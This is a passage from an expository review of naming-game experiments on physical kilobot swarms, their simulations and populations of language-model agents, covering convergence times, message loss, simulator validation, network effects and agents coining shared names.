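The match supports the simulator only for a narrow range of settings. The robots moved at most 7.5 cm between turns, so the trials didn't test the long intervals at which bodies had the clearest effects. They also didn't test a well-connected swarm, because the walls kept even the group of 35 just below the connection threshold. The paper gives only convergence times for the physical runs, so the trials don't confirm that bodies reduce memory use.

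Twenty runs are also too few to detect small differences. If the standard deviation of convergence times is half their mean, comparing 20 physical runs with 200 simulated ones at the usual 5% significance level gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 33%. A simulator could be wrong by 15% and still appear to match. The paper shows the spread of results but reports no statistical test.

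### Did lost messages speed up the robots?

The paper attributes the faster agreement at 2.5 seconds to lost messages, which would make robots that broadcast at the same time swap words less often. The earlier two-agent calculation shows that lost messages can speed up agreement in this way, but the gain is at most 5%, even for a pair that always broadcasts at the same time.

Simultaneous broadcasts should also have been uncommon. If the robots started at random points in their broadcast cycles, then at a period of 2.5 seconds the chance that at least one neighbour broadcasts in the same 0.1-second step as a given robot is about 16% with 35 robots, 9% with 20 and 2% with 5. Few swaps should therefore have happened even without message loss, so lost messages couldn't have prevented many.

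Measurements by Pinciroli and colleagues give some idea of how much interference to expect. They packed 25 kilobots into a square with their bodies touching and had them all send at the maximum rate of two messages a second. Nearly every robot could send, with a success rate of 99.2% relative to a robot on its own. Reception was worse, especially in the centre, where messages from robots on opposite sides were more likely to collide.

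The naming-game trials had much less traffic than the packed square. With 35 robots and a period of 2.5 seconds, a robot had about nine others within 15 cm, which together sent about 3.5 messages a second. In the packed square, the other 24 robots attempted up to 48 messages a second. Losses in the naming game were therefore probably much lower, unless all the robots started their broadcast cycles together, which the paper doesn't specify.

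The paper also argues that losing messages should help, because the simulated agents agreed faster when they broadcast less. But those agents needed fewer broadcasts to agree, not fewer seconds. If losing 15% of messages has the same effect as broadcasting 15% less often, the square-root relation predicts that agreement takes about 8% longer.

A later review claims more than the experiment supports. Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* that message collisions aborted "a significant portion of games" and so reduced memory use. But the 2016 paper didn't measure how many messages the robots lost, and the lower memory use it reports comes from simulations in which no messages were lost.

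Several other explanations remain possible:

| Possible cause | Where the advantage should appear | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages prevent swaps | Short periods and large groups, with almost none for five robots | Discard messages on purpose |
| Back-off and faster message handling prevent swaps | Short periods and large groups | Add them to the simulation without any loss |
| Physical robots turn faster than simulated ones | Mostly at 2.5 s, in groups of any size | Time the turns |
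| Physical robots hear further than 10 cm | At every period | Measure reception at known distances |
| Chance | Anywhere | Do more runs |

Back-off and faster message handling could prevent swaps without losing any messages, because both make it more likely that the second of two senders receives the first sender's message before picking a word. The simulation treats two broadcasts 0.05 seconds apart as simultaneous if they fall in the same step.

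A difference in turning speed would fit the pattern best, because its effect shrinks as the interval gets longer. The kilobot's nominal turning speed is 45° per second, compared with 36° in the simulation. At the nominal speed, robots would spread out 11% faster than simulated ones when the interval is 2.5 seconds, but only 5% faster when it is 7.5 seconds. The researchers calibrated their robots to match the simulation, which should have removed this difference, but Pinciroli and colleagues found that even calibrated kilobots rarely turn at the intended speed.

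Underestimating distances should also speed up agreement, but it should do so at every period, so it doesn't explain why the advantage was clearest at 2.5 seconds. The robots estimated the distance to each sender from the brightness of its signal and ignored senders that seemed more than 10 cm away. If they underestimated distances by 5%, they would have had about 10% more neighbours.

The evidence does not show which of these explanations is right. Message loss is possible, but the traffic seems too light for it to have had a large effect.

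### How to isolate the effect of loss

The first step is to measure message loss from the gaps in each sender's message numbers. Pinciroli and colleagues counted messages by sender in a similar way.

The next step is to add this loss to the simulation and change nothing else. Suitable tools have existed for years. *Kilombo* (2015), a fast kilobot simulator, lets the user set the probability that a message arrives. The 2018 ARGoS plugin by Pinciroli and colleagues can also make messages fail when two robots transmit at once, which is closer to what happens on a real channel. Four sets of simulated runs would separate the main explanations:

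1. No loss and no back-off, as in the original simulation.
2. Loss only.
3. Back-off only.
4. Both.

If loss caused the speed-up, the second set should agree sooner than the first. If the third set agrees sooner instead, the robots benefited from better timing.

A physical test should compare runs that differ only in how many messages are lost. The first runs would give each robot its own time slot so that messages can't collide. With 35 robots and a period of 2.5 seconds, each slot lasts about 70 milliseconds, or roughly two ticks of a kilobot's clock, so the robots' clocks would need regular resetting. The second set would keep the slots but have each hearer discard a fixed share of messages at random. Discarding should slow these runs, because robots that don't speak at once make no swaps for it to prevent. In the final set, the robots would broadcast at random times and discard the same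 share. The result would support the paper's explanation only if discarding shortens these final runs.

*Adaptive Application Behaviour for Robot Swarms using Mixed-Criticality* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Pi-Puck robots communicated by radio while software deliberately dropped messages at rates set by a simulated model of the channel. The results were very similar to those of the full simulation. The paper notes that this is because the losses still came from the model, so the match doesn't show that the model describes a real channel.

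The physical test is practical only if the effect is large. If the standard deviation is half the mean, detecting a 5% difference between two sets of physical runs would take about 1,600 runs per set. Detecting a 30% difference would take about 44 per set. If the effect is as small as the two-agent calculation suggests, only simulation can measure it.

### Later comparisons

No swarm experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the three-level comparison with a naming game. The closest is the 2025 study by Zakir and colleagues, which compared a mathematical model, simulated robots and 50 physical kilobots choosing between two options. The kilobots started evenly divided in a 1 m arena, and a run ended when 70% had supported one option for a minute, or after 20 minutes. The researchers found good qualitative agreement between the levels. They did three physical runs for each of eight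 conditions, enough to confirm the general pattern but not small differences in speed.

*Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) found a similar difference between robots simulated as points and robots simulated with bodies. The robots had to decide which floor colour was more common. When they couldn't collide, adding more of them improved the group's performance until it levelled off. When they got in one another's way, performance eventually fell as the group grew. A simulation that treats robots as points can therefore make adding robots look useful when the swarm is already too crowded.

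Researchers can also learn from old runs if the data are public. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalysed ten earlier runs in which 100 kilobots chose between two identical sites, so neither option was better, as in a naming game with two words. The swarm stayed undecided for a long time before settling on a site. Researchers can compare this undecided period with a simulation if the recordings track the number of supporters over time, rather than only the finishing times.

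### When the task decides who meets whom

The kilobots in the 2016 trials moved at random and had no other task. In a working swarm, the task determines where robots go and which other robots they meet. Later studies have examined how this movement affects the words the robots agree on.

*Influence of a collective behaviour on the Naming Game* (Cambier, Frémont and Ferrante, 2017) combined the game with aggregation, in which robots gather into groups without central control. A robot was more likely to join a large group and less likely to leave it. It could join or stay only if it had a successful exchange, so robots that shared a word gathered. In simulation, each group settled on a different word. Several words survived because movement depended on agreement, as in Lipowska and Lipowski's model.

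This outcome is a failure if the swarm needs a single name, but it can help the swarm divide up work. *Group-size Regulation in Self-Organised Aggregation through the Naming Game* reports that the designer can control the number of groups, and suggests using the groups to split an area into named parts for exploration.

The 2020 review by Cambier and colleagues describes a further version in which the words were settings for the program that controlled aggregation. A robot that adopted a word also adopted the behaviour it encoded. Robots that gathered well had more neighbours, so their settings spread further. Transmission errors changed some of the bits in a word, which produced new settings to try. These errors allowed the swarm to adapt, although in an ordinary naming game they prevent lasting agreement.

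In *Cultural evolution of probabilistic aggregation in synthetic swarms*, Cambier, Albani and colleagues (2021) tested this approach with simulated and real robots and found that it adapted to different experimental settings better than conventional methods. This is evidence from physical robots that naming-game rules can spread useful behaviour, but the experiment doesn't test how quickly a swarm agrees on an arbitrary name.

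Miletitch, Reina and colleagues (2022) studied robots that named food sources while collecting from them, using 50 simulated robots and no physical ones. The experiments also form a chapter of Miletitch (2023), *On different communication modalities between foraging robot swarms*. The robots travelled between a central nest and two sources, each 2.5 m away on opposite sides. They could communicate within 20 cm and broadcast at random times, on average once every 50 to 333 seconds depending on the setting. If several words arrived in the same 0.1-second step, the hearer picked one at random and ignored the rest.

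The robots could recruit one another to a source when they met at the nest. The whole swarm soon chose one source when competition between the two groups was strong, but stayed divided for the length of the experiment when it was weak. Robots mostly met others using the same source, so each group could settle on its own word.

The researchers compared two rules for inventing words. In the classic game, a robot without a word invented one when it first spoke. In the spatial game, it invented one when it first reached a source. To find where the last two surviving words came from, the researchers linked each one to the source nearest to where a robot had invented it.

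In the classic game, the surviving words had almost no connection to the source that most robots were using. Robots often invented words while still searching, then carried them to either source. In the spatial game, the surviving words tended to come from the source that the swarm had chosen. In about 40% of runs, the last two words came from different sources, so the swarm briefly had a name for each. The pattern of meetings was the same in both games, so for the words to gain a useful meaning, the robots also had to invent them in the right place.

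Both games still ended with one word for the whole swarm, because a robot had only one list. To keep a name for each source, Miletitch and colleagues had robots send a location with every word. A hearer compared the location with the circular areas it already knew:

1. If the location was outside every area, the hearer created a new area around it and stored the word there.
2. If it was inside one area, the hearer played the usual game with that area's list.
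3. If it was inside several, the hearer merged them and their lists, then played the game with the merged list.

The swarm typically settled on one area for each source and one word for each area, although new areas occasionally appeared later. Small starting areas located the sources more accurately but took longer to merge. The researchers stopped robots from switching between sources in this test, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the swarm changes its choice.

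Speed could be a problem on real robots. Even the games with a single list took up to 12,000 seconds (more than three hours), and the version with areas took longer. Miletitch suggests robots could speed up agreement by favouring words they hear often, or by fixing a word once enough of the swarm uses it. Physical trials would also have to deal with errors in the robots' estimates of their own positions, which could lead two robots to report different locations for the same source.

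### Validating a simulation against a swarm

A good match in convergence time doesn't prove that a simulation is right, because errors can cancel out. Simulated robots that move too freely but lose too many messages could finish at the right time for the wrong reasons. The following procedure checks the parts before the whole:

1. Decide how large an error is acceptable and how many physical runs are needed to detect it, using the table below.
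2. Run the same program in both places if possible. Both the ARGoS plugin and Pogosim, the Pogobot simulator by Cazenille and colleagues, allow this. Pogosim doesn't realistically model how long a robot takes to run its program, so check on a physical robot that each pass finishes in time.
3. Measure movement. Have each robot drive straight for as long as the planned turning interval, then time a full turn. Include lasting differences between robots in the simulation.
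4. Measure communication at the planned density and broadcast period. Record which messages arrive, by distance and by number of neighbours, and check that the simulator reproduces these figures.
5. Start with points and add walls, turning time, bodies, motion bias, back-off and message loss one at a time. Record convergence time and memory use after each change, so that it is clear what each one contributes.
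6. Compare how many different neighbours a robot hears per minute in the simulation and in the swarm. If these numbers differ, correct the movement or range before looking at convergence time.
7. Do the physical runs in a random order, so that falling batteries or worn legs don't affect one setting more than another. Start from the simulator's positions, set the robots' broadcast cycles in the same way as in the simulation, and record each robot's word list as well as the finishing time.
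8. If the results differ, change one suspected cause at a time in both the simulation and the swarm.
9. Use the corrected simulation to predict the result for a new group size or broadcast period, then test the prediction. Don't adjust the simulation between the prediction and the test.

Step 4 matters even if the simulator comes with a model of message loss. The Pogosim paper contains two formulas for this. For ten robots that each send a two-byte word 60 times a second, the formula fitted to physical measurements predicts that 23% of messages arrive. The formula in the paper's example settings file predicts 99.8%, assuming message size is also in bytes. A designer who copied the example could therefore simulate an almost perfect channel.

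The table gives the number of physical runs needed at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting an error in the simulated mean, at the 5% significance level. These numbers apply when there are enough simulated runs to make the sampling uncertainty in the simulated mean negligible.

| Error in the simulated mean | Runs if the standard deviation is half the mean | Runs if it equals the mean |
|---|---|---|
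| 50% | 8 | 32 |
| 30% | 22 | 88 |
| 20% | 50 | 197 |
| 10% | 197 | 785 |

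## Using language models as the agents

The agents described so far follow a rule that a designer wrote. A program can instead leave some of each agent's decisions to a language model, which generates text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so the program stores each agent's history and includes it in the prompt whenever that agent acts.

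The temperature setting (T) controls how random the reply is. If the model scores one of two words one point higher than the other, it picks that word 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5. Under the ordinary rule, a speaker also chooses at random, but it is equally likely to send any word it holds, and a hearer never misjudges whether it holds a word. A language model can favour some words from the start and can misread its own list.

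### A hearer that answers yes or no

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* keeps most of the ordinary game and replaces only the hearer's check of its inventory. Each exchange works like this:

1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer at random from the whole group.
2. It draws a word at random from the speaker's inventory. If the inventory is empty, it takes one from a pool of 10,000 English words.
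3. It sends the model a prompt that lists the hearer's words and asks "Do we add w to the list?", with the speaker's word in place of w. The model must reply yes or no.
4. After a yes, speaker and hearer both delete every word but that one, even if the hearer did not hold it before.
5. After a no, the hearer adds the word if it lacked it, and the speaker changes nothing.

The question is worded so that a literal reader would say yes to a new word and no to a known one, the reverse of what the rule requires. The researchers accept that other wordings could change their results, but they tested only this one.

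The model can make two kinds of error. If it says no to a word the hearer holds, the agents skip a deletion. If it says yes to a word the hearer lacks, the hearer gives up its whole list for a word it has just heard, as in the voter model. Let h be the chance of a yes to a word the hearer holds, and f the chance of a yes to one it lacks. When two words survive, the lead m grows as

dm/dt = ((3h − 2f − 1)/2)·nAB·m

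where nAB is again the fraction of agents holding both words. With f = 0, this is the earlier equation for skipped updates under the ordinary rule, with its threshold of 1/3. Mistaken yeses raise the threshold for h to (1 + 2f)/3.

The researchers ran groups of 50 to 150 agents on three small models, at 11 temperatures from 0.05 to 2. The last column shows the exponent for how convergence time grows with group size, averaged over temperatures.

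| Model | Yes to a word it holds | Yes to a word it lacks | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 100% at the lowest temperature, 55% at the highest | Up to 50% early in a run at the highest temperature | 1.61 ± 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | About 100% | At most about 15%, falling to zero | 1.28 ± 0.13 |
| Phi-3 14B | 75% at the lowest temperature, 30% at the highest | 5% or less | 1.59 ± 0.47 |

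These exponents are roughly in line with N^1.5, but the test is weak. Going from 50 agents to 150 multiplies the number of exchanges by 5.2 if the exponent is 1.5, and by 4.1 to 5.9 with the exponents in the table. Llama's exponent is also an average over temperatures, and it rose from about 1.3 at low temperatures to 2.0 at the highest. It would take much larger groups to tell whether the language model changes the exponent or only adds a delay that matters less as groups grow.

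Temperature had no consistent effect on how quickly groups agreed. Llama groups took about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest, while Mistral groups took the same time at both. Groups of 150 Phi-3 agents were slowest at the lowest temperature. According to the paper's summary, groups always reached consensus, but its results show Phi-3 agents at that temperature with up to 34 words each on average and no agreement after 175,000 exchanges.

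If agents skipped deletions at a fixed rate of 25%, the earlier balance argument would give a peak of only about seven words per agent, which is too few to explain such long lists. The paper also reports only about seven different words across the whole group during this stretch, so either the lists contained repeats or the averages combine very different runs.

A designer who only wants agreement should let the program check the list, because this takes little compute and is never wrong. If the model has to judge the word for some other reason, the designer can measure how often it errs by using test prompts with short and long lists.

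### Two agents that choose at the same time

Most of the other studies use a protocol that Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli introduced for language models in 2025, similar to the earlier experiment with people. It has no speaker, hearer or inventory. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes it, the program pairs two agents at random from a group of 24, and each picks a name from a pool of ten. If the names match, the exchange succeeds and both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what the other chose.

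The prompt gives the rules and the agent's last five exchanges. According to *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, the university where Baronchelli works, the prompt does not mention a wider group. An agent that expects its partner to pick a certain name with probability b earns 150b − 50 points on average by picking it too, so its best choice is the name its partner is most likely to use. A losing name disappears because the exchanges that featured it drop out of the agents' memories, not because any agent deletes it.

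The groups reliably settled on one name, but some names won more often than others even when agents with empty memories had shown no preference among them. This effect, called collective bias, means that testing one agent alone does not reveal which name a group will choose.

### Why a group can choose what its members do not favour

An agent's first choice shows only how it behaves with an empty memory. Later choices depend on its past exchanges, and how it responds to them can favour one word even if its first choice did not.

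A simplified agent with invented numbers shows how this works. The agent repeats its last word unless its latest exchange failed. After a failure, an agent that said A switches to B 52% of the time, and an agent that said B switches to A 48% of the time. In each failed exchange, A therefore loses one supporter with probability 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, and gains one with probability 0.48 × 0.48, or 23%. Otherwise its number of supporters stays the same. On average, A loses supporters however many it has.

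Now suppose that agents favour A at first, so that 60% of the group starts with it. The standard formula for a random walk with a drift gives A's chance of winning:

| Agents | Runs that A wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

The drift determines which name a large group adopts. In a small group, chance often produces agreement before the drift has much effect, so the first preference still affects the outcome. If the agents had started evenly split, the same drift would have produced a group preference even though the individual members were neutral.

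### What group size does

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Agents chose between two words at a time, from eleven pairs such as *her* and *his*. With two words and a memory of five exchanges, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, so simulated agents could look them up instead of running the model. This made it practical to simulate groups of thousands. Smaller runs that queried the models directly gave closely matching results.

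In groups of 24 agents, interaction strengthened some preferences, created others and reversed a few, based on 1,000 runs for each model and pair. Individual agents of all four models had nearly the same slight preference between *her* and *his*, but QwQ and Phi-4 groups converged on *her*, while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on *his*.

Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. For one pair of words, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest GPT-4o groups shown, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which one word always won ranged from two agents when Llama chose between *short* and *tall* to about 10,000 when QwQ chose between *Black* and *White*. A single Llama agent preferred *straight* to *gay*, and groups reversed that preference only when they had at least six members.

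These thresholds come from groups in which every agent used the same model. They may not apply to neutral labels, because the researchers chose pairs that earlier work had found sensitive to bias. Large Llama groups failed to agree at all on two pairs, *old*/*young* and *less*/*more*.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that above the threshold, groups starting from the same conditions never reach the other word, so the two words are no longer real alternatives. If the choice of word matters, as in a leader election, a designer should therefore test groups of the size that will be deployed, because a result that is fair with 20 agents may not be fair with 2,000.

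### Which networks agree, split or stall

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* used eight fixed networks of 16 agents, in which each agent had three neighbours. The agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten exchanges. Each run lasted 1,600 exchanges.

Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which the paper calls centralised, had tighter neighbourhoods or longer paths. As before, a settled run may still have several letters in use.

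| Memory | Network | Successful exchanges at the end | Exchanges until settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Decentralised | 99.6% | 419 |
| 2 | Centralised | 94.2% | 926 |
| 10 | Decentralised | 85.2% | 615 |
| 10 | Centralised | 89.1% | 190 |

Agents with short memory on a decentralised network came closest to full agreement. Longer memory left more letters in use on both centralised and decentralised networks. It also made runs on centralised networks settle sooner, but only because each neighbourhood quickly fixed on its own letter.

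Remembering old exchanges slows an agent's response to change, because the agents mostly chose the letter that their partners had used most often. Suppose an agent's neighbours all switch from one letter to another. An agent with a memory of two remembers only the new letter after two exchanges, while an agent with a memory of ten needs six exchanges before the new letter is in the majority. Each agent takes part in one exchange in eight, so this takes about 16 exchanges across the group with the shorter memory and 48 with the longer one. Agents that linked separate neighbourhoods had the lowest success rates, because their partners disagreed with one another.

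The researchers also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models, and each made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. This agreement supports the findings about single decisions, but not necessarily those about whole groups, because in the simplified example above, a difference of four percentage points between two switching rates decided the outcome in a large group.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used Flint and colleagues' stored probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, with two words and a memory of five. Apart from the two word pairs on which large Llama groups had stalled, every run on every network met the study's test for agreement. Sparse networks were usually slower to agree. QwQ groups took up to 12 times as long as well-mixed ones when each agent had four random neighbours, and at most 1.8 times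 as long with 16. With Llama, however, well-mixed groups were the slowest for some word pairs.

The network occasionally changed the result. Well-mixed GPT-4o groups of 10,000 always chose *she* over *he*, but when each agent had four random neighbours, 95% of runs ended with *he*. Well-mixed Llama groups of 1,000 or more never agreed on *young* or *old*, while groups with four fixed neighbours per agent always did. That agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled everyone's neighbours before each exchange, so repeated contact with the same few agents must have produced it. Fixed neighbours almost never led to agreement on *more* or *less*.

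Differences in experimental setup may explain why the two studies seem to give conflicting results on whether sparse networks split. The 16-agent groups chose from ten letters and stopped after 100 rounds of N exchanges. The larger groups chose between two words and had up to 100,000 rounds, and in some settings they took more than 200 to agree. Some of the split 16-agent groups might therefore have agreed with more time. The larger study also used random links, which create few of the tightly connected neighbourhoods where a local word can persist.

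### How a persistent minority shifts a settled name

Agents that never give up their word can also convert groups of language-model agents. In the 2025 experiments by Ashery and colleagues, the minority needed for this ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model. The size needed also depends on where the minority sits in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* reports a median of 3% on the network with the largest hubs if the minority occupies the hubs, 16% if its members are placed at random and 35% if they have the fewest neighbours.

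The size of the minority needed to switch a group from one word to another also depends on the two words. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of DeepSeek agents and found a pair of words for which 3% was enough in one direction but more than 63% was needed in the other. A smaller minority can sometimes succeed by first moving the group to a third word, but fewer than 10% of such detours lowered the number needed.

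Some Llama groups that started in full agreement on *her* or *short* abandoned the word even without a minority favouring another. Unlike agents following the ordinary rule, a language model can still produce a word that nobody has used recently. A system built on language models should therefore keep checking for agreement after it has passed its test.

### Overlap, delay and loss remain untested

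All of these naming-game experiments ran one pair at a time, including the yes-or-no study, the 2025 experiments, both studies by Flint and colleagues and both network studies. None varied transmission delay or message loss, and no 2026 naming-game study with language models appears to have done so. The nearest evidence comes from El and colleagues, whose communities of language-model agents behaved similarly with synchronised and asynchronous updates. That comparison concerns update order in a different task and does not cover lost messages.

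The robot results can't fill this gap, because they depend on what a fixed rule does with each word. If two language-model agents choose names and only one learns the outcome, their memories no longer match, and nobody has measured how that affects a group. Overlap raises a similar question, because an agent that takes part in two exchanges at once would answer both from the same out-of-date prompt.

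A first test could use the stored probabilities instead of running the models. A simulator could imitate delay by looking up each choice using the agent's memory as it stood a few exchanges earlier, and imitate loss by leaving an exchange out of one agent's memory with a fixed probability. In both cases, the agent would still have one of the 1,365 memories for which the probabilities already exist. Runs with live models would still be needed to confirm the results, since a real prompt might also include a notice that a message had failed.

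### Names that agents coin for themselves

Outside these experiments, no program makes agents name the same object or rewards them for using the same name. In *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, Price, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) tracked the names that agents coined in 2,557,395 messages from 44,845 agents or accounts. The settings were eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared.

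Agents with more exposure to a name were more likely to adopt it, and adoption peaked near the agent that coined it. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names did better. Most of the names that spread across a town within hours were for tools and proposals.

The low rate of sharing is consistent with the experiments. In the naming game, a group has one object and a reason to agree on its name, whereas an agent in a town may coin a name for something that only two others will ever mention. That name can be useful without spreading. Because the need for a name varies from case to case, these records also can't be used to calculate a convergence time to compare with N^1.5.

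Observation can show that shared names arise without a game to prompt them, and which names tend to spread, but not that exposure causes adoption. Agents near the coiner see a name more often, but they may also be working on the same project and have more use for it. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that shows a new name to randomly chosen agents. Observation also can't show how delays or lost messages affect the result, because nothing varies them independently. Another problem with this kind of evidence is a lack of repetition. Baronchelli noted in September 2026 that researchers had run each of the worlds in Emergence World, an experiment with eight small populations of agents, only once.

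Price and colleagues ran follow-up experiments in which agents introduced labels for objects with no distinguishing features. Separate populations settled on different labels, which is stronger evidence of convention because nothing about the objects could have suggested the labels.

Copying can produce popular names without agreement. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined usernames that agents chose on a public wiki, many of them built from pieces such as "Scout" and "Helper". A model in which newcomers copy recent pieces and occasionally invent one predicted 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the data. It also predicted that the most common piece would appear in 477 names, compared with 432 in the data. Pieces rose and fell in popularity. Copying is enough to explain the pattern, though other processes could also produce it.

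*Does socialization emerge in AI agent society* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that vocabulary kept changing and that agents adapted little to one another. The paper attributes the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory, but it did not test whether adding one would produce consensus.

Small groups often fail to share a name even when researchers set up the conversation. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study of newly coined Korean words, groups of four agents running on the same open-weight model formed a shared name in 0% to 60% of sessions, depending on the model, even though only two of the four had to report the same label. In groups that mixed four different models, two of the models proposed 25 of the 31 names that became shared. An agent's willingness to propose names therefore seems separate from its willingness to adopt them, whereas every agent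 in the naming game has to do both.
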